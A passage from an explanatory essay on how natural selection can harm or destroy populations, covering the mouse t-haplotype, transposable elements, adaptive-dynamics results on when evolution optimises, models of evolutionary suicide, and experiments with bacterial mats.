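In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that some mice have a driver on the male sex chromosome that causes only sons to be born. He mentions speculation that group selection keeps this driver rare, and predicts that if mice could fly and so formed a single population, the driver would reach fixation and the species would die out.

The description fits Hamilton's imaginary Y well, but not the t-haplotype, the best-known driver in mice. Presgraves and colleagues explain that the t-haplotype is a set of linked genes on chromosome 17, which is not a sex chromosome. Males with one copy pass it to 90–100% of their offspring, both sons and daughters, while females pass it to the usual half. Depending on the variant, mice with two copies die as embryos or are sterile.

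For the lethal variants, one can calculate what would happen in a single well-mixed population. Let H be the share of adults with one copy, and d the share of a carrier male's sperm that succeed and carry the t-haplotype. It is then in a share d·H of fertilising sperm and H/2 of eggs, so d·H²/2 of embryos get two copies and die. The share of carriers stops changing at

H = 1 − √(1/d − 1).

If d is 0.9, two thirds of adult mice would be carriers and a fifth of all embryos would die. That is a heavy loss, but mice can have large litters. The t-haplotype would never reach fixation, because no mouse with two copies survives. Where two copies instead make males sterile, every fertile male still has at least one ordinary chromosome and passes it to some of his young.

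The *doublesex* driver also does most of its damage in individuals with two copies, yet it destroyed its populations because so few ordinary copies were passed on. Females with one copy of the driver passed the ordinary gene to fewer than 1% of their young, and males to about 4%, too few to replace the fertile females. By contrast, a male mouse that passes the driving chromosome to 90% of his young passes the ordinary one to the other 10%, and a female passes the ordinary one to half of hers.

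No more than about 30% of wild mice carry the t-haplotype, and in some populations none do, so something must keep it below the predicted two thirds. Group selection may contribute, since small groups in which the t-haplotype becomes common will lose many embryos, but there is better evidence for the role of females mating with multiple males. *Meiotic drive changes sperm precedence patterns in house mice* reports that carrier males father very few young when their sperm compete with an ordinary male's. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, which describes the t-haplotype's decline in a wild population, adds that genes that reduce its drive seem to be nearly absent in nature.

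*Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* found no sign in 682 litters that selection favours females that mate with several males, even though a female carrier of the t-haplotype loses about 40% of her litter if she mates only with a carrier male. Any such selection would be hard to detect, because carriers were so rare in that population that only about 1% of matings would have been between two of them. Females may therefore mate with several males for other reasons, and limit the spread of the t-haplotype as a side effect.

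Merging all mice into one population would remove any protection that separate groups now provide, but females could still mate with several males, and mice with two copies of the t-haplotype would still not be viable. Yudkowsky's prediction would be right for a driving Y chromosome that had no suppressors and did not seriously harm its carriers, but not for the t-haplotype.

### Transposable elements

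Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can insert copies of themselves elsewhere in an organism's genome. They gain by multiplying within the carrier, while drivers gain by excluding rivals from its eggs or sperm. If a parent has one copy of an element, each offspring has a one-half chance of inheriting it. If the element then adds a copy to another chromosome, the chance of inheriting at least one rises to three quarters. An element can therefore spread through a sexual population without benefiting its carriers, even if it harms them slightly.

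Transposable elements do harm mainly by causing mutations, since they can land in a working gene. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of P elements, which seem to have first appeared in fruit flies in the mid-twentieth century and spread to every population of the species within 50 years. The Alu element occurs hundreds of thousands of times in human DNA. Transposable elements make up the largest part of the DNA of many species, and Presgraves and colleagues consider most of them parasitic, although some have since acquired essential functions.

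Sex allows a harmful element to spread in this way. In a purely asexual population, every copy stays in the line of descent in which it arose, so an element that harms its carriers becomes rarer along with them.

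## When does selection maximise something? (1995–2011)

Driving genes and wasteful contests show that selection can harm a population, but it might still maximise some other quantity. After all, ecologists often predict an animal's traits correctly by asking what would be best for it. Between 1995 and 2011, a small group of mathematicians and theoretical biologists worked out when this reasoning is valid.

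### Evolution as a series of invasions

The group worked within adaptive dynamics, an approach that treats evolution as a series of invasions by rare mutants. Its main simplifying assumptions are that organisms reproduce clonally and that mutations are rare and have small effects (Metz 2012, *Adaptive dynamics*). Because mutations are rare, the resident type has time to settle into a steady state before the next mutant appears. The residents set the environment, which includes an individual's rivals, as it did for Fisher. A mutant type has almost no effect on this environment while it is rare, but if it replaces the residents, it sets a new environment for the next mutant.

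A type Y has a long-run growth rate g(Y, E) in environment E, and residents of type X create the environment E_X. The invasion fitness of a mutant Y is g(Y, E_X), its growth rate while rare. The residents' growth rate, g(X, E_X), is zero, because their population neither grows for ever nor disappears. A mutant can spread if its invasion fitness is positive. The selection gradient is the slope of invasion fitness at the residents' trait value. If the gradient is positive, mutants with a slightly larger trait value can invade.

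Trees competing for light illustrate the process. A tree that is taller than its neighbours gets more light, but it has to spend resources on its trunk. Suppose that a tree of height h metres, in a stand of N trees of height H, has the growth rate

g = 1 − N/1,000 − 0.001h² + 0.04(h − H).

The second term is the effect of crowding, the third is the cost of the trunk, and the last is the light gained by being taller than the neighbours. The numbers are illustrative. For the residents h equals H, so the last term vanishes, and their number settles at N = 1,000(1 − 0.001H²). The invasion fitness of a mutant of height h is then

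0.04(h − H) − 0.001(h² − H²),

and the selection gradient is 0.04 − 0.002H.

| Residents' height | Selection gradient | Number of trees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.04 | 1,000 |
| 5 m | 0.03 | 975 |
| 10 m | 0.02 | 900 |
| 15 m | 0.01 | 775 |
| 20 m | 0 | 600 |

In a stand of 5-metre trees, a 6-metre mutant has an invasion fitness of 0.029. Once every tree is 6 metres tall, none gets extra light, but each still has to grow a taller trunk, and the stand shrinks from 975 trees to 964. The stand can't return to 5 metres, because a 5-metre tree would now be shaded by its neighbours and have a growth rate of −0.029.

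Selection stops at 20 metres, where taller and shorter mutants both do worse than the residents, so this height is an ESS. Each tree then gets as much light as it would if all the trees were at ground level, but the stand has 400 fewer trees because of the trunks. The model leaves out other ways real trees may gain from height, such as spreading their seeds further.

The approach also gives the speed of evolution. In the standard equation, a trait changes in proportion to the selection gradient, the population size, the mutation rate and the variance of mutations' effects. If mutation stays the same, the trees at 15 metres gain height about a quarter as fast as at 5 metres. Nguyen and Vural (2021) start from this equation in *Extinction in complex communities as driven by adaptive dynamics*, but caution that the approach applies only to asexual, well-mixed communities in which mutations are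 rare.

### When one number is enough

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, define an optimisation principle as a function of the trait that evolution maximises regardless of any limits on the available types. If the function only had to work for one set of available types, one could find where evolution stops and then invent a function that peaks there, which would predict nothing.

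The simplest case is a tank in which several types of microbe live on one nutrient. If the nutrient is at level R, type i grows at rate b_i·R − d_i, where b_i measures how well it feeds and d_i is its death rate. Its growth rate is zero when R = d_i/b_i. A type living alone multiplies until it reduces the nutrient to that level.

Suppose that type A has b = 0.2 and d = 1, while type B has b = 0.05 and d = 0.2. In a fresh tank with R = 20, A grows at a rate of 3 and B at only 0.8. But A stops growing once it has reduced the nutrient to 5, and B still grows at 0.05 at that level. B then reduces the nutrient to 4, where A declines at 0.2. The type that can survive on the least nutrient wins, even though it grew much more slowly when the nutrient was plentiful.

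Here selection maximises −d/b. It can do so because the types affect one another only through R, and more of the nutrient is better for all of them. Metz and colleagues proved that every optimisation principle needs something similar. There must be a score V for types and a measure of quality Q for environments such that

g(X, E) is positive, zero or negative exactly when V(X) + Q(E) is.

The environment may affect different types' growth rates in complicated ways, but a single number, Q, must be enough to determine which types can grow. For the microbes, Q is R and V is −d/b.

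This condition is sufficient because it ensures that every successful invasion raises V. Residents of type X have zero growth, so Q(E_X) = −V(X). A mutant Y can invade if V(Y) + Q(E_X) is positive, that is, if V(Y) > V(X).

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that selection maximises some score V under any limits. Then it must do so when X and Y are the only types available, so Y can invade X exactly when V(Y) is greater than V(X). One can now label each environment E_X with the number −V(X), and this label determines which mutants can grow there. (Metz and colleagues extend the argument to environments that several coexisting types set together.)

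Because Q(E_X) = −V(X), each rise in V lowers the quality of the environment by the same amount. Selection therefore keeps making the environment worse until only the type that can tolerate the worst conditions remains. Metz and colleagues call this a pessimisation principle, or *Verelendungs* principle, after the German word for impoverishment. In *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) write that "the worst attainable world remains". In the tank, that world has a nutrient level of 4.

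Early experiments with algae and bacteria confirmed the nutrient rule. But the rule can fail if the nutrient level fluctuates, because one type may cope better with shortages and another may exploit gluts faster. Describing the environment then generally takes more than one number.

### Which quantity selection maximises

Even when selection maximises something, what it maximises depends on how crowding harms the organisms. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, showed that this quantity may be lifetime number of offspring, population growth rate or one of many others. Their example was the age at which a hypothetical organism matures.

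Suppose that, without crowding, an early type leaves 3 offspring at age one and then dies, while a late type leaves 6 at age two. The late type has more offspring in its lifetime, but the early type grows faster, multiplying by 3 each year compared with about 2.4.

- If crowding kills the same share of every age group each year, a population of the early type settles when a third survive each year. A late mutant has to survive two such years, so it leaves only 6/9, or 0.67, offspring. Selection maximises the growth rate, and the early type wins.
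- If crowding kills only newborns, the early type settles when a third of newborns survive. A late mutant then leaves 6/3, or 2, offspring. Selection maximises lifetime offspring, and the late type wins.

To choose between the two measures, one therefore has to know which individuals die, not just that the population has stopped growing.

Pathogens also do not always evolve to maximise R₀, the number of new infections that one case causes in a population otherwise free of the disease. According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, the belief that they do was long close to dogma among epidemiologists. The team tested this belief with models in which infected hosts neither recover nor reproduce. If crowding only reduces births, the strain that can persist on the fewest healthy hosts wins, and it also has the highest R₀.

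If healthy hosts instead raise everyone's death rate, selection still favours the strain that needs the fewest healthy hosts, but this may not be the one with the highest R₀. Suppose a population levels off at 4,000 hosts without the disease, and its death rate is 1 + S, where S is the number of healthy hosts in thousands. A mild strain infects at a rate of 2S and causes no extra deaths. A severe strain infects at 4S but adds 3 to the death rate. At S = 4, each mild case causes 2 × 4/5 = 1.6 new infections and each severe case causes 4 × 4/8 = 2. The severe strain reduces the healthy hosts to 1,333, but a mild case still causes 1.14 new infections at that level, so the mild strain invades. It reduces the healthy hosts to 1,000, at which point each severe case causes 0.8 new infections.

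If infected hosts also add to the crowding, the strains respond to both the number of healthy hosts and the number of infected hosts. Gyllenberg and colleagues show that no optimisation principle exists in this case.

### Population size

Selection can also maximise population size. According to Metz and colleagues, it does so if total population density is the only part of the environment that the population changes, and higher density is worse for every individual. Suppose that each individual leaves a/(1 + N/1,000) offspring, where N is the population size and a is the number of offspring without crowding. A type with a = 2 levels off at 1,000 individuals. A mutant with a = 2.2 leaves 1.1 offspring in that population, so it takes over, and the population grows to 1,200. The worst environment here is the most crowded one, so the pessimisation principle implies a large population.

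This changes if types also differ in how much each individual harms the others. In another of Metz and colleagues' models, the environment depends on the total load from all individuals. Suppose the mutant still has a = 2.2 but fouls the water three times as much as a resident, so it counts as three individuals in the crowding term. The first mutant still leaves 1.1 offspring, because one individual hardly affects the total. The mutant type takes over as before, but the population now shrinks to 400, because 400 of these mutants foul the water as much as 1,200 individuals of the cleaner type.

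Selection has still maximised a and produced the worst environment that any available type can survive in. But a doesn't include the harm that each individual does to the others. Selection favours neither the clean nor the dirty type when both have a = 2.2, although one forms a population three times as large as the other. If the dirty type had a = 2.21, it would replace the clean one.

The trees in the first model also have a score, V(h) = 0.04h − 0.001h², which peaks at 20 metres. It includes the light a tree gains by growing taller and the resources its trunk uses, but not the light its neighbours lose. The corresponding measure of environmental quality is Q = 1 − N/1,000 − 0.04H. It falls from 0 to −0.4 as the stand rises to 20 metres, so the environment becomes worse for a tree of any given height even though there are fewer trees.

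### When types cannot be ranked

The tree model has a score only because it makes the loss from shade proportional to the difference in height. In reality, a plant that is already in deep shade loses little more if its neighbours grow taller still. Suppose that shade can never reduce the growth rate by more than 0.35. The invasion fitnesses for three heights are then:

| Mutant | Among 0 m residents | Among 10 m residents | Among 20 m residents |
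|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| 10 m | +0.30 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 20 m | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |

Ten-metre trees can invade ground-level plants and 20-metre trees can invade 10-metre trees, but ground-level plants can invade 20-metre trees, because they gain more by not growing trunks than they lose to shade. No score can rank the three. Ground-level plants can grow among 20-metre trees but not among 10-metre ones, whereas a 10-metre tree does worse among 20-metre trees than among its own kind. The better environment for one type is the worse one for another, so no single measure of environmental quality works for all three, and crowding and the neighbours' height have to be counted separately.

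Gyllenberg and Service (2012), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the existence of an optimisation principle*, gave a general test. Leaving aside ties and some mild technical conditions, selection has an optimisation principle unless at least one of three things occurs:

- two types can each invade the other;
- two types can each keep the other out;
- three types form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors.

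A single counterexample rules out an optimisation principle. Hawks and doves can each invade the other, so neither can have the higher score. When two animals dispute a prize, the rules "first arrival stays" and "first arrival leaves" can each keep the other out, so again neither can score higher. For continuous traits, one can check by plotting which mutants can invade which residents. If a principle exists, swapping the mutant and the resident always reverses the sign of invasion fitness. Swapping the 0-metre and 20-metre plants does not reverse it.

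### What optimal reasoning can predict

These results partly support both sides of the dispute over fitness maximisation. Birch objected to general guarantees of maximisation, and here it is valid only under a condition that can be checked. But ecologists who use maximising models now know they must show that one number captures the environment's effect on which types can grow, and then find the score that matches it. Showing that a trait helps its bearer, or that a population is stable, is not enough.

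It is hard to say how often the condition holds in nature. Metz and colleagues think it rarely does, and that optimisation principles are common in published models mainly because modellers choose simple models. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) likewise conclude from later work that evolution rarely optimises the properties of populations or ecosystems.

According to Gyllenberg and colleagues, maximising models often work because a type at an ESS has the highest growth rate of any available type in the environment it has created. Someone who measures that environment can therefore predict the trait by working out what would do best there, much as researchers in Grafen's programme work out the best behaviour in given circumstances. Under the first tree model, for example, a forester who took the neighbours' height of 20 metres as given would correctly find that 20 metres is the best height, but this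 would not explain why the neighbours are that tall.

The method becomes unreliable for predicting how a population will evolve after a change in fishing rules or climate. The environment will then change as the population evolves, so evolution may not stop at the optimum calculated for today's conditions.

Even a valid optimisation principle does not guarantee that the population can survive at the optimum. If the light advantage in the first tree model were 0.08 per metre instead of 0.04, the score would peak at 40 metres, but a stand taller than about 32 metres could not replace itself.

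## How ordinary selection can drive a population extinct (theory, 1994 onward)

Evolutionary suicide is the extinction of a population through the spread of a trait that selection favours within it. An example would be trees evolving to a height at which their stand cannot replace itself. Most species that ever lived have died out, and biologists often blame a failure to adapt to environmental change. Parvinen (2005), in *Evolutionary suicide*, instead reviews models in which a population that could have sustained itself evolves traits that make its survival impossible, without driving genes or an outside disaster.

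### Competitors that grow too large

Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams published two of the earliest models in 1994. One of them concerns traits, such as body size, that help an animal win contests. In this model, as Geritz and Kisdi (2007) describe it in *Evolutionary Arms Race and Disarmament*, an animal larger than its opponents gets more food, but its size also either increases the food it needs for upkeep or lowers its chance of survival, regardless of its opponents.

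Matsuda and Abrams modelled this cost as a reduction in carrying capacity, the number of individuals the habitat can support. According to their abstract, quoted on the web page *Is there any evidence that sexual selection may lead to extinction* (2019), competition within a species can drive size upward until the species dies out. This does not happen if size gives only a small advantage, or if carrying capacity falls quickly enough as size increases.

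A simplified calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that a habitat supports 10,000 animals of the smallest type. Each step up in size reduces the competition an animal suffers from the current residents by 20%, but lowers the carrying capacity by 10%. Let an animal's growth rate be 1 minus the competition it suffers, measured as a fraction of the carrying capacity for its size. Residents at their carrying capacity have a growth rate of 0. A mutant one step larger has a growth rate of

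1 − 0.8/0.9 = 0.11,

so it takes over, and the population shrinks by 10%. The next mutant then has exactly the same advantage. After 22 steps fewer than 1,000 animals are left, and after 44 steps fewer than 100. Competition does not ease as the animals become scarcer, because the food available to them shrinks at the same rate. In this version no type is strictly unable to survive, but sooner or later a run of bad luck will finish off so small a population.

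The outcome changes if each step lowers the carrying capacity by a larger percentage than the last, for example 1% for the first step, 2% for the second, and so on. The advantage then disappears when a step would lower the capacity by 20%, so size stops rising after 19 steps, with about 1,300 animals left. The reductions grow in roughly this way when the sizes of food items follow a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale. Matsuda and Abrams found self-extinction when they replaced that curve with a differently shaped distribution, and they called for more data on which shapes occur in nature.

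### Why a smooth decline usually stops short of extinction

In the tree model with a light advantage of 0.08 per metre, only 39 trees remain when the stand is 31 metres tall. A 32-metre mutant still has an invasion fitness of 0.017, although 32-metre trees decline at a rate of 0.024 even without crowding. The mutant would therefore take over and the stand would disappear. But the model assumes that 39 trees shade a shorter neighbour as heavily as 1,000 would.

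If the gain from extra height is instead proportional to the number of trees, the selection gradient becomes 0.08·(N/1,000) − 0.002H, where N is the number of trees and H is their height in metres. It reaches zero at about 21.5 metres, with 538 trees still standing. If the light advantage is ten times as strong, height stops increasing at 30.4 metres, with 76 trees left. A stronger advantage leaves fewer trees but never eliminates them all, because the gain from extra height shrinks as the number of trees falls.

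The same argument works for many other models. A mutant whose trait is slightly beyond the limit for survival would decline even in an empty habitat. If the residents' numbers fall smoothly toward zero as their trait approaches that limit, a mutant that arises among residents that can barely survive meets hardly any competitors. Its invasion fitness is close to its growth rate in an empty habitat, which is negative, so it cannot spread.

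Evolutionary suicide therefore generally requires that a small change in the trait abruptly take the population from a substantial size to zero. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, treat this requirement as established and work out what else must hold at the point of collapse for suicide to occur. A point of collapse is harmless if selection moves the population away from it.

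### A model with a sudden drop

Sudden drops can occur when individuals do worse as their population becomes sparse, for instance because they have trouble finding mates. Ecologists call this an Allee effect. Below some critical density, a population with a strong Allee effect declines even when food is plentiful.

Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, study consumers that feed on a living resource with an Allee effect. Let R be the density of the resource, C the density of the consumers, and s the intensity with which each consumer harvests. With the numbers they use,

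dR/dt = R·[18R/(1 + R) − 1 − 8R] − s·R·C

dC/dt = C·[0.9·s·R − 0.1 − 6C].

The term 18R/(1 + R) is the resource's birth rate per head, which falls toward zero when the resource is rare. Its death rate per head is 1 + 8R, which rises with crowding, and s·R·C is the harvest. Consumers turn what they eat into offspring, and they die faster when there are more of them. Without consumers, the resource grows only if its density is between 0.125 and 1.

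A mutant consumer with harvest intensity s′ has the invasion fitness 0.9·(s′ − s)·R, because residents and mutants suffer the same deaths. The selection gradient is 0.9R, so selection favours harder harvesting as long as any resource remains. Setting both growth rates to zero gives two equilibria for each value of s, one stable and one unstable:

| Harvest intensity | Resource, stable equilibrium | Resource, unstable equilibrium | Consumers, stable equilibrium | Selection gradient |
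|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

At first, harder harvesting supports more consumers. Beyond an intensity of about 3, their numbers fall and the two equilibria move toward each other. The equilibria meet at an intensity of 4.283 and vanish. After that, no combination of consumer and resource densities can persist. The resource falls below a density of 0.125, where it would decline even without consumers, and the consumers starve.

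Just before the collapse, the resource is at 29% of the density it would have without consumers, and the consumers are at about 60% of their peak. A mutant that harvests slightly harder still gets more food than its neighbours, and while the mutant is rare, its extra harvest barely affects the resource. The argument about smooth declines does not apply to this population, because the mutant never encounters a nearly empty habitat.

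### Prey that become too cautious

Matsuda and Abrams's other 1994 model ends in a sudden drop of this kind, although its prey have no trouble finding mates. Vitale and Kisdi (2018) explain in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* how predators can cause an Allee effect. A predator that has caught something spends time eating and digesting it. When prey are plentiful, most predators are therefore busy at any moment and each prey animal is fairly safe. When prey are scarce, most predators are searching, so each prey animal is in more danger.

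The evolving trait is how much effort the prey put into foraging, which brings in food but exposes them to predators. If predators are numerous enough, a prey animal that forages less than its neighbours leaves more offspring. As this caution spreads, predators catch fewer prey, so more of them are searching at any given time. In one version of the model, the share of predators that are searching is 1/(1 + c·n), where c is the foraging effort and n the density of prey. With an effort of 1 and a density of 2, a third of them are searching. If effort drops to 0.8 and density stays the same, the share rises to 38%, and each hour of foraging becomes more dangerous for all the prey. That favours still more caution. The prey also get less food and become scarcer, which further raises the share of predators that are searching.

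The process sometimes stops at a stable level of foraging effort, but in other cases the stable equilibrium disappears first and the prey die out. Vitale and Kisdi prove that in this model prey can evolve to extinction by foraging less but never by foraging more.

The prey can evolve to extinction only if the predators live mainly on something else. If the predators depend on the evolving prey, their numbers fall when it becomes scarce, which reduces predation. Vitale and Kisdi add a second prey species to cover the cases in between. They find that the first prey's evolution can allow the second to invade the community, and that the second prey's arrival can then allow the first to evolve to extinction.

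### Harm that does not fade with numbers

The argument for a sudden drop assumes that a habitat with very few residents is much like an empty one for a mutant. This assumption fails if fitness depends on each type's share of the population rather than on the number of individuals. With the toxic gas gene, for example, a single carrier among ten non-carriers makes up 9% of the population and leaves 1.21 offspring, while a carrier alone in an empty habitat makes up 100% and leaves 0.735. The gene can therefore invade a population that has almost disappeared, even though its carriers could not survive by themselves. Its 5% advantage is the same among ten individuals as among a million, so the population can decline smoothly to zero.

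Some infections similarly spread according to the share of people infected more than their density. Sexually transmitted diseases are an example, because people may have just as many sexual partners in a population half the size. Boldin and Kisdi's 2016 paper, *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, is about pathogens that spread in this frequency-dependent way. "Non-catastrophic" here means without a sudden drop.

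Suppose, for illustration, that each host has 0.5 offspring a year, all born healthy, and that healthy hosts die at a rate of 0.3 a year. A host infected with a mild strain makes two infectious contacts a year, each with a randomly chosen host, and its death rate is 0.2 higher. The healthy share of hosts then settles at 28%, and the host population can still grow at a rate of 0.056 a year.

A severe strain makes six infectious contacts a year and adds 0.5 to the annual death rate. While it is rare, each case produces 6 × 0.28, or about 1.67, new cases a year and ends at a rate of 0.8, so the strain grows at a rate of 0.87 and replaces the mild one. Only 9% of hosts are then healthy, and the host population shrinks at a rate of 0.25, halving about every 2.7 years. The mild strain cannot come back because its cases would decline faster than the host population, at a rate of 0.32.

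Neither strain's rate of spread changes as the hosts die off, so nothing in the model stops the decline. If contacts became rarer as the number of hosts fell, the severe strain would start to disappear once its cases made fewer than 0.8 contacts a year, and the remaining hosts could recover.

A gene that bacteria pass to their neighbours can spread in the same way. Blath, Paul and Tóbiás (2023), in *A stochastic adaptive dynamics model for bacterial populations with mutation, dormancy*, report that earlier work found such transfer can lead to evolutionary suicide. In their own model, a strain that is better at transferring its genes divides more slowly, but it converts other cells at a rate that does not depend on population size. If the gain from conversion exceeds the loss from slower division, the strain can spread however few cells remain.

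### When selection maximises something

In the consumer model above, consumers respond both to the amount of resource and to crowding by other consumers, so no single number can describe their environment. Selection therefore has no optimisation principle in that model. Gyllenberg and Parvinen showed that, in models that do have one, suicide cannot happen through the meeting of a stable and an unstable equilibrium. Parvinen and Dieckmann found that it can still happen in another way, even though the winning type in such models is the one that can tolerate the worst conditions.

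They removed direct crowding among consumers, the 6C in the second equation. Consumers then affect one another only through the resource, and selection maximises s, the harvest intensity. The type with the highest s can live on the least resource, as in the nutrient tank. The equilibrium density of the resource is 0.1/(0.9·s), which is 0.74 when s is 0.15 and 0.50 when s is 0.222.

Just above 0.222 the equilibrium becomes unstable. Consumers multiply until they have eaten too much, most of them starve, the resource recovers, and the cycle repeats. The swings grow as s rises, and when s reaches about 0.2238, the resource falls too low during the cycle to recover. Selection for the most efficient consumer thus destroys the consumer's food supply. The equilibrium still exists, at a resource density of almost 0.5, but the population no longer stays near it.

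Parvinen and Dieckmann's other example is even simpler. With population size x measured in thousands, the next generation has the size

x′ = s·x²·e^(−x).

In a population of size x, each individual leaves s·x·e^(−x) offspring. The factor x is an Allee effect, perhaps from the difficulty of finding mates, and e^(−x) is the effect of crowding. A type with s = 20 always leaves 20/19 as many offspring as a type with s = 19, whatever the mix of types or the population size. Selection in this model therefore raises s without any frequency dependence.

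The trouble comes from fluctuations. The largest next generation follows a population of 2,000:

| Growth factor s | Largest possible generation | Generation after that | Critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10,290 | 69 | 56 |
| 20 | 10,830 | 47 | 53 |

Below the critical size, individuals leave fewer than one offspring each. A crash from the highest peak leaves the population just above that size when s is 19, so it recovers, but just below it when s is 20, so it dies out. The threshold is s = 19.63. When s is slightly above this, the population may fluctuate for many generations before it reaches a peak high enough for the crash to take it below the critical size.

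The warning signs differ between the two routes. When a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet, the population may decline gradually before it collapses, and a fishery manager, for example, might notice in time. In the models with fluctuations, average numbers may not fall steadily, so growing or changing swings in population size are a better sign of danger.

### What can prevent it

Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest that evolutionary suicide may be fairly common, since the fossil record contains a huge number of extinctions and seldom shows what caused them. But their models leave out things that would often stop the process, which may help explain why there are still so many species. The simplest is a drawback for the individual. In the consumer model, harvesting harder has none, so selection keeps favouring it. If chasing food took energy, the selection gradient could reach zero before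 the resource collapsed.

A second trait may evolve in response and prevent extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann cite work in which females evolve resistance to harassment by males, which stops the males from driving the population extinct. Division into local populations can also help, because individuals can leave a group that is evolving toward extinction, and because neighbours in small groups are often relatives, which favours restraint. But they add that kinship favours restraint only if individuals stay close to home, and selection also acts on how far they move.

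Dormancy is a less certain protection. Many bacteria can shut down almost completely and restart later. In Blath and colleagues' model, dormant cells do not compete, reproduce or receive genes from others, so they might preserve an older type while a harmful one spreads among the active cells, and then restart the population after the harmful type has died out. But the model cannot test this idea, because Blath and colleagues assume that the population always stays near its usual size and explicitly exclude evolutionary suicide.

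### Small populations and chance

The equations so far assume that populations are large enough for chance to average out. But a population near extinction is small, so its fate may depend on which type happens to die first.

In *Public goods games in populations with fluctuating size* (2017), McAvoy, Fraiman and colleagues simulated a dilemma in which cooperators give up some of their offspring to produce a benefit that everyone shares equally. In one set of runs, each cooperator gave up a tenth of its offspring, and the population as a whole received twice what its cooperators had given up. Defectors on their own left slightly fewer than one offspring each, so they could not survive without cooperators. The defectors' advantage over cooperators depended only on the share of each type, not on population size.

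The runs began with five cooperators and five defectors. In about 85% of them, the whole population soon died out. In the other 15%, the defectors died out first by chance. The cooperators then multiplied until crowding limited them to around 900 individuals, a figure calculated from the model's equations. In the run that McAvoy and colleagues describe, they were still thriving after a billion generations. The surviving populations therefore contained only cooperators, although selection favoured defectors in every mixed population.

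This kind of rescue depends on the population being small. There is a negligible chance that 2,500 defectors will all die out before 2,500 cooperators do, since the defectors also leave more offspring. McAvoy and colleagues found that larger populations can be protected in another way, by mutation that steadily supplies new cooperators. Each offspring had a 1% chance of taking a random type instead of its parent's, and the habitat had room for about 5,000 individuals.

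When cooperating reduced a cooperator's offspring by 0.2%, cooperators were fairly common but produced too little benefit, and the population died out. When the reduction was 1% and the benefit was proportionately larger, the population settled at about 1,500 cooperators and 3,500 defectors. Selection still worked against cooperators, but mutation replaced the ones that were lost. Lowering the mutation rate could therefore drive the population extinct.

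McAvoy and colleagues expect similar results if mutations produce defectors more often than cooperators, unless the difference is extreme. It may well be extreme for a trait that depends on a working gene, because mutations usually break a gene much more easily than they repair it. In such cases, migration is a more plausible source of new cooperators. McAvoy and colleagues point to a model in which local populations boom and bust as defectors take over, while migrants bring cooperators back and the total population stays roughly steady.

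A takeover that only shrinks a population can also lead to its extinction by chance. In Huang, Hauert and Traulsen (2015), *Stochastic evolutionary games in dynamic populations*, the size at which a population of one type levels off is proportional to the payoff its members get from one another. If defectors get a quarter of the payoff from one another that cooperators would, their takeover reduces a population of 100 to 25. Both sizes are stable in the equations for large populations. When births and deaths are random, every population eventually dies out, but the expected time until it does grows rapidly with its size. McAvoy and colleagues prove that in their model this time grows at least exponentially with the habitat's capacity.

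### When another species dies out

Selection within one species can also drive another species extinct. In the consumer model, the resource collapses first, and the consumers die out only because they have nothing else to eat. Consumers with another source of food could destroy the resource and survive.

An arms race with another species can also drive an evolving species extinct. *Coevolution of the reckless prey and the patient predator* (Berardo and Geritz, 2021) models stand-offs in which a prey animal hides while a predator waits outside. Selection acts on how long each waits. In one outcome, the predator leaves at once and the prey never comes out. In another, the predator never leaves. In the third, their coevolution drives the predator extinct.

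In a community of many species, evolution can also harm species indirectly. If two competitors evolve in response to each other, their own numbers may hardly change, but small changes in how they affect a third species may harm a fourth. Nguyen and Vural derived formulas to predict which species will disappear next as the strengths of all these interactions gradually change, and tested them on simulated communities of 100 species. A forecast based only on each species' abundance and initial rate of decline correctly picked the first species to die out 54% of the time. Including the effects of neighbours' neighbours raised this to 93%.

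## Laboratory and field evidence of selection harming populations (2003 onward)

Theorists disagree about how often evolutionary suicide happens outside their models. Parvinen and Dieckmann suspected that it might be fairly common, while Nguyen and Vural describe extinction through a species' own adaptation as rare. To demonstrate a case, an observer would have to show that an inherited trait spread at its rivals' expense, that the population suffered as it spread, and that the population would have done better without it. Experiments in which driving genes destroyed caged populations of flies and mosquitoes come close to this standard. Evidence that ordinary selection does the same is thinner. The best of it comes from microbes, which pass through dozens of generations in a week and which researchers can regrow with or without the trait.

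### Bacterial mats that break up

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows well in a still tube of broth until oxygen runs out everywhere except near the surface. Paul and Katrina Rainey reported in 2003 that mutants then appear that overproduce a glue-like polymer, so their daughter cells stay stuck together and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the extra polymer slows growth. While food and oxygen were still plentiful, the sticky cells grew at only 80% of the rate of ordinary smooth ones.

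The Raineys then started new tubes with sticky cells alone. By the fifth day, mutants that made no mats had evolved. Biologists call such cells cheats because, inside a mat, they get oxygen thanks to other cells' glue without spending resources on glue themselves. When the Raineys grew the two types together, cheats made up 24% of the cells in the mats by the third day. The Raineys measured the damage by loading mats with glass beads until they collapsed. Mats of sticky cells held 432 milligrams on average, compared with 79 for mats with cheats. The mats in the mixed tubes collapsed abruptly after the fourth day.

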